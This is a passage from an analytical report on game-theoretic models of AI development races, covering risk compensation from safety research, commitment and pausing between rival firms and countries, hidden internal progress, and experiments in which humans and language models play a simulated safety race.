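The first-shot rule makes players switch to high capability earlier, while it is still more dangerous than low capability. With enmity at 0.6, reducing the full risk from 35 to 28 percent would do no harm under the random-order rule, because tied players would stay at low capability. Under the first-shot rule, the same reduction would raise the eventual risk from 8.7 to 29.4 percent. Under either rule, two players choosing high capability are not as safe as two choosing low until the full risk falls to about 8.3 percent.

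Most of the response to a safer technology doesn't depend on the order of attempts. Each percentage-point reduction in the full risk raises the payoff from switching alone by 0.01 under the first-shot rule and by 0.0075 under the random-order rule. Three quarters of the added incentive would therefore exist in any race with this trade-off and these chances, and the other quarter comes from the guarantee of going first.

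That quarter reflects a change in the value of the first shot. Suppose research turns some of player i's disasters into wins and leaves its chance of a stall alone. In each such case, i's payoff from going first rather than second rises by 1 if j's attempt would have been either a win or a disaster, and doesn't change if j's would have stalled. Each percentage point off i's disaster risk therefore adds

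0.01 × (1 − sⱼ)

to the value of the first shot for i, whatever the level of enmity.

Improving the rival's safety has the opposite effect. It weakens the motive to forestall the rival, but it also makes the rival more likely to win, which strengthens the motive to beat it. On balance, each percentage-point reduction in j's disaster risk lowers the value of the first shot for i by 0.01 × (1 − e)(1 − sᵢ). When a low-capability player faces a high-capability rival whose disaster risk falls from 0.30 to 0.20, the forestalling term drops by a third, from 0.135 to 0.09, but the total drops only from 0.2975 to 0.2775.

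A player's eagerness to go first therefore depends partly on whether safety techniques are shared. Between two high-capability players with enmity at 0.6, the first shot is worth 0.3705 to each. If only one of them cuts its disaster risk from 0.30 to 0.20, the first shot becomes worth 0.4655 to that player and 0.3325 to the other. If both make the cut, it is worth 0.4275 to each. Sharing removes only part of the extra eagerness, because winning has become more likely for both.

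Forestalling isn't necessary for safety research to backfire, since Proposition 1 still holds in the paper's variant with private risks.

### Compensation without a rival

Competition isn't necessary either. Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation* models a single laboratory that chooses how capable an AI system to deploy. If S is the amount of safety work that outsiders have done and C is capability, a catastrophe is avoided with probability exp(−C/S). The laboratory gets C + k if there is no catastrophe and 0 if there is, where k measures how much better life without AI is than a catastrophe. It therefore maximizes

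exp(−C/S) × (C + k),

and its best choice is C = S − k, as long as S is larger than k. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is then exp(−(1 − k/S)).

If k is 1 and S is 1, the laboratory deploys nothing and there is no danger. If S rises to 2, it chooses a capability of 1 and the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls to 61 percent. If S rises to 4, it chooses 3 and the chance falls to 47 percent. These choices are reasonable by the laboratory's own standards, since its expected payoff rises from 1 to about 1.21 and then 1.89. It prefers to take most of the benefit of safety work as capability. Misjudgment can make matters worse, for instance if a laboratory overestimates how well a technique works.

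Different kinds of safety progress have opposite effects in Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms, which has no first shot. A lower risk at any given distance beyond the safety threshold favors racing, while a threshold that advances faster favors restraint.

Suppose that a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and the threshold moves at half the firms' top speed. Suppose also that the hazard, the rate at which disaster strikes once the leading firm is past the threshold, is constant. Of the paper's two patterns, its conditions then allow only racing when the hazard is below 0.5, only restraint when it is above 1, and either one in between. Cutting the hazard from 0.9 to 0.4 would therefore rule out restraint. Leaving it at 0.9 and speeding the threshold up to 0.7 of top speed would instead rule out permanent racing, because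 a firm would gain less by getting ahead of the threshold.

### Cheaper computing power

Making systems safe also takes resources, and a change in the price of those resources affects both safety and performance. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers that buy computing power and divide it between the two. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance, so a small lead improves its odds but does not guarantee a win. The paper considers both the case where each developer poses an independent risk of disaster and the case where only the winner poses a risk.

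In the model, performance grows with the computing power spent on it, raised to a power b. The odds of avoiding a disaster grow with the computing power spent on safety, raised to a power a, but shrink with performance, raised to a power θ. If a developer doubles both budgets, it multiplies its odds of avoiding a disaster by

2^(a − θb).

With a and b both at 0.5, doubling the budgets multiplies the odds by 1.19 if θ is 0.5, leaves them unchanged if θ is 1, and multiplies them by 0.71 if θ is 2. Jensen and colleagues find that comparing θ with a/b also determines how a price change affects identical developers. More expensive computing power makes them safer if and only if θ is greater than a/b, meaning that safety gets harder quickly enough as systems improve.

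These findings come from solving the model numerically for many combinations of values, so they are regularities that have not been proved to hold in general. How they apply also depends on how safety scales with computing power, which, according to the paper, has been researched far less than how performance scales. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, by contrast, the number of firms determines whether extra resources reduce the danger.

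A subsidy to one developer can also backfire by pushing a rival to cut corners to keep up. If the subsidy is large enough, though, rivals can barely compete, and the favored developer can be very safe. When safety is costly for high performers, helping the more productive developer is better than helping the less productive one, though in one of the paper's examples helping neither is better still.

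Subsidizing the developer that fears disaster more doesn't always help either. Its less worried rival may respond by cutting safety more than the cautious developer would have if the rival had received the money. In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of the work, Jensen concludes that changing prices alone doesn't look especially promising, and that discounts for developers that pass a safety audit would probably work better.

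### When an improvement is large enough

GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, released in 2022, lets the public explore a related model by Trager, Bova, Emery-Xu, Stafford and Dafoe. It poses a puzzle in which researchers discover how to align many AI systems with little loss of performance, and every company and government learns the method, but some years later the deployed systems are as risky as before.

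Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the tool with Trager, explains the puzzle as risk compensation. The discovery makes a system of any given performance safer, but companies use the improvement to build higher-performing systems until they reach a performance boundary, where further performance is too expensive. After that, safety improvements reduce the risk. Large improvements may therefore reduce risk even when small ones don't, and companies that care little about safety may benefit most because they are already at the boundary.

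Trammell makes the same point about aircraft. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, almost nobody would fly and there would be fewer crashes. Early safety improvements led people to start flying. Later ones made each flight much safer without making people much more reckless, because passengers would gain very little from flying as dangerously as possible.

Modeling Cooperation considers a net increase in risk very unlikely in practice. In its model, net risk rises only if an improvement works at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds large increases partly because its capability levels are so coarse that tied players can settle on a much safer version.

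When enmity is 0.3 and players can choose only low or high capability, safety research that cuts the full risk from 22 to 20 percent undermines their restraint, and the eventual risk starting from a tie rises from 8.7 to 21.0 percent. If players could also choose any level in between, they would already be at maximum capability before the cut. The research would then have no restraint to undermine, and the eventual risk would fall from 23.1 to 21.0 percent. The first-shot rule can therefore make safety research more or less likely to backfire, depending on how finely players can adjust capability.

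A commenter on Trammell's post raised a similar objection about AI, arguing that developers weren't holding back much for safety, so safety work could do little to reduce their restraint. Trammell broadly agreed that this was true at the time, but thought there was a good chance it would change as systems became more dangerous.

More safety work may reduce risk less than a limit on speed would. In the main scenario of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, laboratories spend 5 percent of their computing power on safety. Requiring all of them to spend 25 percent would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 54 percent, while the common rule on research would cut it to about 4 percent. Even with the larger safety budget, each laboratory would still gain as much from speeding up.

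Which technology researchers make safer can matter more than the size of the improvement. *Safety Not Guaranteed* suggests that researchers sometimes withhold safety results about the most powerful weapons until the improvement is substantial. Its example is fully autonomous weapons, which major powers have avoided for fear of terrible mistakes but might field after a partial safety improvement. Researchers could instead work on making a less powerful version safer, so that states prefer it to the more dangerous one.

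In the running example, with enmity at 0.6, if the risk of high capability is cut from 30 to 26.5 percent, the eventual risk from a tie falls from 31.5 to 27.9 percent. The same 3.5-point cut to the risk of low capability, from 5 to 1.5 percent, makes mutual low capability an equilibrium again, with an eventual risk of 2.6 percent.

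## Choosing first, pausing first and being seen to do so

So far, the players in the running example have chosen without seeing each other's choice. Suppose instead that one of two tied players, A, chooses its capability level first and can't change it. Its rival, B, sees A's choice before making its own. The first-shot rule still decides whose attempt takes effect first, so B can choose second and still get the first shot.

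With enmity (e) at 0.6 and a continuation value of −0.3, B's best responses lead to these results.

| A's choice | B's best response | A's payoff | B's payoff | Risk of disaster in the period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Not deploying** | Low | −0.47 | −0.20 | 0.05 |
| **Low** | High | −0.70 | −0.3235 | 0.3025 |
| **High** | High | −0.5205 | −0.5205 | 0.315 |

A does best by not deploying. If A chose low capability, B would choose high to secure the first shot, and if A chose high, B would match it. When A doesn't deploy, B doesn't have to compete for the first shot, so it uses its safer version. The risk of disaster is then less than a sixth of the risk when both choose at the same time.

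Compared with simultaneous choice, A gains 0.05 and B gains 0.32. Each player would therefore rather choose second, although making the first attempt is worth 0.37 when both attempts are high-capability. A player is best placed when it sees its rival's choice and then makes the first attempt.

Under the random-order rule, A would choose low, B would do the same, and each would get −0.3525. Neither would have to stand aside, and A wouldn't need to bind itself, because low capability is its best response once B has chosen low. When the players' only problem is coordination, they can solve it if one goes first and the other sees its choice.

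### What the commitment has to cover

Under the first-shot rule, A needs a commitment it can't undo. If A could change its mind after B had chosen low, it would switch to high and get −0.3235 instead of −0.47, leaving B with −0.70. B would foresee the switch and choose high from the start, which would return both players to −0.5205.

B's attempt stalls half the time, so A also has to consider what happens after a stall. Standing aside is better for A than choosing high only if A's continuation value is above about −0.40. If each player has a 25 percent chance of learning after a stall and both then go back to choosing simultaneously, A's continuation value is about −0.42. Standing aside is then worth −0.532, slightly less than the −0.521 from choosing high, so A would refuse to stand aside. The gap would be wider if A had to choose first in every period.

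Taking turns solves this problem. If B chooses first in the next period, standing aside now is worth −0.454 to A. The eventual risk of disaster falls from 31.5 percent to 7 percent.

A laggard can gain more than a tied player by binding itself. In the full solution at e = 0.6, the laggard gambles and gets −0.721, while the leader chooses high capability and gets −0.328. If the laggard could visibly rule out an attempt at the start of each period while continuing to learn, the leader would choose low capability. The laggard would then get −0.617 and the leader −0.137, and the eventual risk would fall from 32.1 to 11.1 percent. Once the leader has chosen low capability, the laggard would gain only 0.003 by gambling after all. That gain is enough to make the leader prepare for a gamble when the laggard can't bind itself, which leaves the laggard 0.10 worse off.

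### Favorites and underdogs

Economists have studied early commitment mostly in contests where players spend effort to win a prize and there is no risk of a shared disaster. For example, suppose a prize is worth 1.5 to one player and 1 to the other, and each player's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. The player that values the prize more is the favorite, because it has a better than even chance of winning when both choose their effort simultaneously.

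| Who chooses first | Favorite's effort | Underdog's effort | Favorite's payoff | Underdog's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither** | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| **Favorite** | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| **Underdog** | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.17 |

A favorite that chooses first spends more than it otherwise would, because this discourages the underdog. An underdog that chooses first spends less, because the favorite then spends less too. Dixit (1987), in *Strategic Behavior in Contests*, finds both patterns in contests between unequal players. Baik and Shogren (2008), in a reprinted comment with the same main title, point out that total spending rises when the favorite commits first and falls when the underdog does.

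Both players in the illustration do best when the weaker player chooses first. *More on more efficient rent seeking and strategic behavior in contests* (1994) restates Wolfgang Leininger's result that, if the players can decide when to choose, the weaker one also goes first in equilibrium, and total spending is lower than with simultaneous choice.

In the running example, A holds back so that B will too, as an underdog would, even though the players are identical. It would have no reason to do this in an ordinary contest. Possajennikov (2009) proves in *Commitment in symmetric contests* that, for a standard class of contests between two identical players, neither can gain by committing. The proof covers contests in which each player bears only the cost of its own effort. In the technology race, a player also bears the danger its rival creates.

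Hoffmann and Rota Graziosi (2010) study such shared costs in *Endogenous Timing in General Rent-Seeking and Conflict Models*. In their model, effort spent fighting over a prize also shrinks the prize. Even identical players can then gain by committing, and sometimes the favorite leads. In one example, two players divide their resources between producing a prize and fighting over it. Both gain if one goes first, but the first player's payoff rises by only 2 or 3 percent while the second's rises by more than 23 percent, so each would prefer the other to go first.

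The running example has the same difficulty. Suppose each player independently decides whether to choose early or late, and that they choose simultaneously if they pick the same time. In one equilibrium A goes first, and in another B does. If the players have no way to know which equilibrium to expect, they may randomize, with each choosing early about 14 percent of the time. One of them goes first in only about 24 percent of races, and in the rest both choose high.

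People in laboratory contests follow the theory only partly. Shogren and Baik (1992), in *Favorites and Underdogs*, found that favorites who moved first did spend more than they would in simultaneous play. But Weimann, Yang and Vogt (2000), in *An experiment on sequential rent-seeking*, found that the second mover had the advantage in a contest where theory predicted the first mover would.

### If the rival has to pay to look

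A visible commitment may be worthless if seeing it costs anything. Morgan and Várdy (2005) prove this for standard contests in *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*. If the first player always chooses the same effort, the second already knows what it will see, so it won't pay to look. The first player then can't influence the second, and both choose as they would if they moved simultaneously.

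The result changes if the second player can observe how well the first player's effort worked, because luck affects performance and the second player can't work out the outcome in advance. Morgan and Várdy find that commitment then keeps its full value as long as the cost of observing is low enough. A rival may therefore find the first player's test results more useful than its budget.

Commitment can also remain valuable if the first player is sometimes unpredictable. In *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, Pelosse (2024) lets the second player pay for a more precise signal of the first player's choice, and finds equilibria in which a favorite that chooses first randomizes and benefits from its commitment.

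Randomizing has a similar effect in the running example. Suppose looking at A's choice lowers B's payoff by 0.01. If A always stood aside, B would stop looking and choose low, and A would then choose high. But in one equilibrium, A stands aside about 94 percent of the time and otherwise chooses high, while B looks about 74 percent of the time and chooses low when it doesn't look. A still gets −0.47, and the risk for the period is about 0.065. In another equilibrium, both choose high and B never looks.

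### Stopping for good

Commitment and observation are also central to *Racing to Ruin*, in which Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that advance at the same speed until they stop. A firm that stops can't start again, but it keeps earning profits from what it has built. These profits rise with its own technology level and fall with its rival's. Only the firm at the frontier creates risk, and only while it is advancing. The model has no sequence of attempts, so neither firm gets to try first.

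Suppose first that each firm sees at once when the other stops. A firm that advances a little further raises its profits by some percentage but risks losing all its future profits. Past some point, the risk outweighs the gain even for a firm that expects its rival to stay where it is. If one firm stops at that point, the other will want to stop as well. Each firm knows this, so it can end the race by stopping, and no equilibrium takes the technology any further.

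The same calculation for a firm whose rival never got started gives a lower limit. A monopolist would stop there, and at least one of the two competing firms always gets that far. The firms can't both stop at the same moment before the upper limit, because either would gain by continuing alone against a rival that could no longer respond. This incentive resembles the one to get slightly ahead of an equal rival under the first-shot rule, except that the gain comes from a lasting lead in profits.

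In one of the paper's examples, the upper limit is

(1/κ) ln((β + γ/2)/λ₀),

where β is the rate at which a firm's progress increases the size of its prize, γ measures how strongly a lead increases its share, λ₀ is the initial hazard and κ is the hazard's growth rate. The paper's charts use β = 0.3, λ₀ = 0.2 and κ = 0.4. If a lead has no effect on shares, both limits are about 1.0 unit of time, and the chance of a disaster before the firms stop is 22 percent. If γ is 1, they are about 1.9 and 3.5 units, and the chance of disaster is between 44 and 78 percent. So even when firms can see each other perfectly and are certain to stop, they may stop very late.

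Fudenberg and Koh also discuss the case where the second firm's technology adds to the danger, as a laggard's attempt does under the first-shot rule. They conjecture that if one firm stopped, the race would become safer for its rival, which might then race for longer. In the running example, B's attempt also becomes safer for B when A stands aside, but B responds by choosing its less dangerous version because it no longer has to compete for the first shot.

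### Slow news and distrust

Now suppose a firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. A firm that stops first falls behind during the delay, and the danger continues because its rival is still advancing. If the delay is usually too long, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, though stopping can still be one.

In the paper's main example of slow news, the hazard (λ) is constant. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, its rival's progress lowers them at rate β, and r is the discount rate. Racing forever is an equilibrium if the average delay is longer than

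(λ − α + β)/(rα).

With the paper's values of λ = 1, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and r = 0.1, this comes to 15 units of time. At a hazard of λ = 1, a race lasts 1 unit on average before a disaster, so in this example racing forever is self-sustaining only if the news is extremely slow. If the average delay is 2 units, stopping first is worth 3.2 times a firm's current rate of profit, racing forever is worth 1.2 times, and both firms stopping at once is worth 10 times.

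Even when news is fast enough to rule out an endless race, each firm would rather stop second, so each waits for the other to stop in a war of attrition. This war can't last long if news is fast, because the firm that holds out gains only until it learns that its rival has stopped, while every moment of waiting exposes both to disaster. Fudenberg and Koh show that the expected overshoot past the upper limit shrinks to zero along with the average delay.

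Distrust can do more harm than delays in learning what a rival has done. Suppose each firm might be a type that never stops, whatever its rival does. With the same values and an average delay of 2 units, the paper's formulas give three ranges.

| Chance that the rival is rational | Possible equilibria |
|---|---|
| **Below about 9 percent** | Both race until disaster |
| **About 9 to 17 percent** | Rational firms stop together at once, or both race until disaster |
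| **Above about 17 percent** | Rational firms can stop together at once, and two of them are unlikely to race forever |

If each rival has a 50 percent chance of being rational, two rational firms race forever at most 4.4 percent of the time. The thresholds are low because a race at this hazard is almost hopeless, so stopping is worth the risk even when the rival is probably irrational. Firms need more trust in each other to stop when the technology is less dangerous. If the hazard is 0.6 instead of 1, every equilibrium is an endless race unless a firm thinks its rival is at least 38 percent likely to be rational.

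Faster news of whether a rival has stopped doesn't always help when trust is low. If there is about an 8 percent chance that the rival is rational, two rational firms can still agree to stop on a fixed date when the news takes 3 units of time to arrive on average. If it takes 1 unit, they can't, because each would do better to keep racing until it had confirmed that the other had stopped. When the average delay falls below about 0.56 units, restraint is possible again because stopping first becomes worthwhile.

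All these results assume that the danger ends when the firms stop. If the danger instead stays at the level already reached, a firm can't reduce it by stopping. Even severe danger then gives the firm a reason to stop only if going further would increase it.

### Pausing and starting again

In their second model, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let firms slow down, pause and resume whenever they like. They ask when companies that care only about profit would slow AI development without a government forcing them. The question comes from a proposal Dario Amodei made in September 2026 to slow development so that safety research could catch up. Leaders of other American AI companies, including Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, soon supported it.

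Here, too, only the more capable firm creates danger, but no firm moves first. A firm that pauses after passing the safety threshold remains dangerous until the threshold catches up. Firms can avoid all risk by pacing, which means advancing together exactly as fast as the threshold.

The ranges of hazard follow from the earlier figures for this model, in which a firm's own progress raised its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowered them at a rate of 1, and the threshold moved at half the firms' top speed. If both firms race instead of pacing, each advances faster by half of top speed, so its profits grow faster by 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5. When the hazard is below 0.5, racing is better for both firms, so neither will agree to pace.

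A leader that slows down alone loses more growth than it would if its rival slowed down too. The loss is 0.5 × 2 = 1. When the hazard is above 1, avoiding the danger for a while is worth more than this loss, so a leader at the threshold slows down even if its rival never will, and always racing is no longer an equilibrium. When the hazard is between 0.5 and 1, both firms would rather pace, but neither can bring this about by slowing down alone.

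A firm can sustain pacing in this middle range by threatening to race forever if its rival ever stops pacing. Fudenberg and Koh show that the threat works whenever both firms always prefer pacing to racing. They also find cases in which firms that can respond to the whole history both do better than they would by pacing, because they take turns at risky development.

The same threat fails in the running example at e = 0.6. Two tied players that always choose low capability get about −0.361 each. A player that switches alone to high gets −0.316 plus 0.025 times its expected payoff after two stalls. Even if the punishment were as bad as certain disaster, the player would get −0.341, so it would still switch. A high-capability attempt against a low one leaves the race unsettled only 2.5 percent of the time, so the rival rarely gets to retaliate. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the gain from cheating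 is gradual, and the other firm usually has time to respond.

### When progress is hidden

An AI company may use its best system internally for some time before outsiders know about it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models this as a fixed delay between developing a capability and deploying it. Profits, danger and the rival's knowledge all depend on what a firm has deployed. A firm that starts racing in secret therefore builds a lead throughout the delay, before its rival can respond, and it may keep that lead for the rest of the race.

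With the rates above, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard beyond the threshold, the paper's formulas give the longest lag at which pacing is still an equilibrium. For scale, the last column shows how much a firm's profits would grow over that lag if it raced and its rival stood still.

| Hazard | Longest lag that allows pacing | Profit growth over the lag |
|---|---|---|
| **Below 0.5** | None | |
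| **0.6** | 0.09 | 19% |
| **0.75** | 0.27 | 70% |
| **0.9** | 0.61 | 238% |
| **1 or more** | Any | |

Pacing is possible with more secrecy when the technology is more dangerous. Near the bottom of the middle range of danger, even a short lag undermines pacing, although both firms would still prefer to pace. Mutual racing is also an equilibrium for any lag.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment. For example, an outside evaluator such as Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) could track this progress from inside the company. This would shorten the lag without requiring firms to deploy anything sooner. Unlike under the research-sharing pact described earlier, rivals would learn how capable a system was without learning how to build it.

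### A moratorium between unequal countries

Countries may also differ in how much they gain from a pause. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, two countries simultaneously choose to race or pause, and only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe costs C. In this report's terms, enmity equals W/(1 + C), so a higher C has the same effect as lower enmity.

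A country pauses in response to a pause if C is at least

(W/(1 − s))(1 − exp(−(1 − s)/σ))q − 1,

where s is the probability that a racing winner avoids catastrophe, σ measures the role of luck and q is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. The threshold for pausing against a country that races is higher, because the pausing country is then more likely to lose. With s at 0.85, W at 1 and σ at 0.1, the formulas give these results for different leads.

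| Leader's advantage | Only racing is stable | Mutual racing and mutual pausing are both stable | Leader pauses and laggard races | Only pausing is stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | C below 1.6 | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | C above 8.9 |
| **0.1** | C below 2.8 | C from 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | C above 4.3 |
| **0.2** | C below 1.4 | Never | C from 1.4 to 3.6 | C above 3.6 |

A lead makes it easier for the leader to pause but harder to get both countries to pause. A mutual pause is stable only if the harm from a catastrophe is above a threshold, which rises from 1.6 to 3.6 as the lead grows from 0 to 0.2, because the laggard becomes more likely to lose if both pause.

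The paper argues that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because governments and the public have come to expect more harm from a loss of control. It cites open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments began setting up in 2023. This evidence shows growing concern, but a stable pause also depends on how much countries think they would gain by winning. If they now expect to gain more than they used to, they may be no closer to pausing.

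Another difficulty is that, in the model's formulas, one country still wins after both pause, with the same odds as if both had raced. A mutual pause in the model is therefore closer to an agreement to develop superintelligence slowly and with perfect safety than to an agreement not to build it. A real ban would also remove the winner's prize, which could make a ban more attractive to a laggard and less attractive to a leader.

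A visible pause helps only if the other country would want to follow it. Two equal countries with C at 3 could settle on pausing if one of them paused first. But if the leader's advantage is 0.2 and C is 2, the laggard races when the leader pauses, because racing raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. The laggard would pause if it were sure that the leader would respond to racing by racing too, since it gets −0.20 if both race and 0.12 if both pause. The leader can't credibly threaten this, because once the laggard is racing, the leader gets 0.51 by pausing and only 0.45 by racing. To stop the laggard, the leader would have to commit in advance to racing if the laggard does.

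## Evidence from experiments and past races

There seems to be no experiment on the first-shot rule itself. The closest is the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, in which Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired people online to play rival companies. Of the 471 participants they recruited, 340 finished, and most of the others ran out of time or failed a comprehension test.

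In each round, the two companies choose at the same time between a safe move, which takes a company 1 step forward, and an unsafe move, which takes it 1.5 steps. If both choose the safe move, each earns 1 point. If both choose the unsafe move, each earns 2. If they choose differently, the unsafe company earns 2.4 points and the safe one earns 0.6. The game lasts at least five rounds, and from then on it has a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The company that is ahead at the end wins a prize of 100 points, which the companies split if they are tied.

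The winner may then suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. The chance of a setback is the share of the winner's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The loser faces no setback and keeps its points from the rounds, however many unsafe moves it made.

As under the first-shot rule, the smallest lead gives the same advantage as a large one. The payoffs below, calculated from the rules for a race of nine rounds (the expected length), show how much this matters.

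| A player's moves | Rival's moves | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All safe** | All safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| **One unsafe** | All safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| **All unsafe** | All unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| **One safe** | All unsafe | 17 | 17 | 17 |

Against a rival that never takes a risk, a single unsafe move raises a company's share of the prize from half to all of it and adds at most a 10 percent chance of a setback. A player gets the same increase by becoming slightly more capable than a rival who was equally capable. But when both companies always play unsafe and the maximum risk is 90 percent, a company would rather fall just behind, because the loser can't have a setback.

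The main difference from the first-shot rule is that the runner-up never gets an attempt. If the winner has a setback, nobody gets the prize, whereas under the first-shot rule a stall gives the other player its turn. Setbacks also harm only the winner, so nobody gains by preventing a rival's disaster. The companies build their leads over several rounds while watching each other, instead of choosing a capability level once.

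### What the players did

After the first round, participants made unsafe moves 64.0 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, 55.8 percent when it was 60 percent, and 56.4 percent when it was 90 percent. Domingos and Han had planned to compare only the two higher levels and expected more caution at 90 percent, but they didn't find it. The 10 percent group, which they added later, was significantly less careful than the other two. A separate gambling task, meant to measure each participant's taste for risk, did not predict how they played.

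The rival's last move was the best predictor of whether a player chose an unsafe move. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had made an unsafe move as after a safe one. Players therefore seem to have been responding to each other, which players under the first-shot rule can't do within a period.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe play, is weaker. If both players had just played safe, each step of lead cut a player's odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter. This result is barely significant, and it isn't significant when the analysis ignores first-round choices. If the player had just made an unsafe move, the estimated effect is reversed, with leaders more likely to make another. One reason may be that players get ahead by making unsafe moves, so the leaders include many people who were reckless from the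 start. These analyses were exploratory, and the researchers warn against reading them as cause and effect.

The experiment shows that many people accept a large personal risk to avoid losing a race. It is weaker evidence about whether they would accept a risk to everyone.

### The same game with language models

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the game against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, the share of moves that were unsafe was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73 and 83 percent for three Gemini models. For humans, it was 56 percent.

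The next table shows how often the five models with a full breakdown played unsafely at each level of maximum risk. The last row gives the prediction of an evolutionary model of the game, in which players imitate strategies that earn more.

| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Humans (from round 2)** | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% |
| **Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite** | 100.0% | 80.1% | 69.9% |
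| **Gemini-3-Flash** | 100.0% | 72.3% | 53.9% |
| **Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite** | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% |
| **GPT-5.4-nano** | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% |
| **GPT-5-nano** | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% |
| **Evolutionary model** | 99.2% | 98.0% | 1.9% |

Neither the humans nor these five models closely matched the prediction that almost everyone would switch to safe play between 60 and 90 percent risk. Claude Opus 5 came closer in one respect, since it nearly always played unsafe at the lowest risk and almost never did at the highest. Domingos and Han could fit their human data only by assuming that players experiment a lot and respond weakly to differences in earnings.

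GPT-5.4-nano's average was almost the same as the human average, but the rival's last move was the best predictor of a human's next move and one of the worst predictors of GPT-5.4-nano's. Individual humans also varied far more than most of the models. Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play. Humans showed all eleven, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three.

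They also ran 180 races with three, four or five companies, using only the two GPT models.

| Companies in the race | Unsafe moves by GPT-5-nano | Unsafe moves by GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| **Three** | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| **Four** | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| **Five** | 21.9% | 84.0% |

Unsafe play didn't rise steadily with the number of companies for either model. Adding companies also changed the payoffs in each round and lengthened the instructions, so even a clear trend would have been hard to interpret. Theoretical models differ on whether more competitors make a race more dangerous, and these races don't settle the question.

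It is also unclear how well the language models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and found that it recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time. The models' choices also depended on the kind of executive they were told to play. Unsafe play was 50 to 98 percentage points higher, depending on the model, when the executive was described as the boldest rather than the most cautious. These results might be useful to a laboratory that put such systems in charge of competitive decisions, but they are poor evidence about how governments or companies run by people would behave.

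### Bidding for first place

Experiments on all-pay auctions test a narrower part of the argument, which is whether people outbid each other when the highest bidder wins the whole prize and everyone pays their bid. With two bidders and a prize of 100, the average bid in the equilibrium described earlier is 50.

Ernst and Thöni (2013), in *Bimodal Bidding in Experimental All-Pay Auctions*, tested this with 52 students in groups of two or three. In pairs that stayed together for ten rounds and saw each other's past bids, the average bid was 42, not significantly different from the prediction. When the researchers reshuffled the groups every round and gave no feedback, the average was 59.5. Despite these averages, people mostly bid either very little or close to 100. Ernst and Thöni explain this by supposing that people avoid risk when they stand to gain and seek it when they stand to lose.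 A high bid makes a loss less likely but larger, so someone who dislikes small losses nearly as much as big ones will bid high.

If people in a technology race had a similar attitude, they would tend to avoid intermediate capability levels, even where the calculations favor them. Their restraint would also be harder to predict, because the same person may hold back in one round and go nearly to the limit in the next.

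Larger groups bid far more in total than the prize was worth. Gneezy and Smorodinsky (2006), in *All-pay auctions*, had 120 students bid for a prize of 100 points in groups of four, eight or twelve. Total bids should have averaged 100, but they exceeded the prize in 141 of 150 rounds and were still two to three times its value in the tenth round. Only 4 of the 120 students made a profit, and 102 lost money.

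Experience helped somewhat, as total bids in groups of twelve fell from 490 in the first round to 240 in the tenth, mainly because most of the students stopped bidding. By then, group size made no significant difference to the total. Players in a race with one decisive attempt would not have ten rounds to learn.

The runner-up's prospects may matter too. *Prize Scarcity and Bidding Behavior in All-Pay Contests with Multiple Prizes* (Allison, Lepore and Shafran, 2016) found that overbidding disappeared when the number of prizes increased but the number of players did not, and persisted when both increased in proportion. The second attempt under the first-shot rule is a little like a second prize, but it is worth very little between two high-capability players because the first attempt rarely stalls. If scarcity drives people to overbid, the pressure to overbid should be strongest between those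 players.

### Bidding at the limit

*Designing Contests Between Heterogeneous Contestants* tests more closely the prediction that both players choose the maximum, in an experiment with 240 participants in Bonn. The prize was worth 180 to the stronger bidder and 60 to the weaker one. In one version, nobody could bid more than 29 and a coin toss decided ties. In theory, both should then always bid 29.

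Stronger bidders bid exactly 29 in 84 percent of cases, and weaker bidders did so in 68 percent. This supports the theory reasonably well. The one large exception is that weaker bidders bid nothing 22 percent of the time. Against the bids people actually made, bidding the limit would have earned them about 6 on average, and no other bid would have earned more than 3.

Some laggards in a real race might also give up when, according to the calculations, they should compete. Giving up should be less common in a race where a disaster would harm every player, because quitting doesn't protect a player from its rival's mistakes, but the experiment can't show how much less common.

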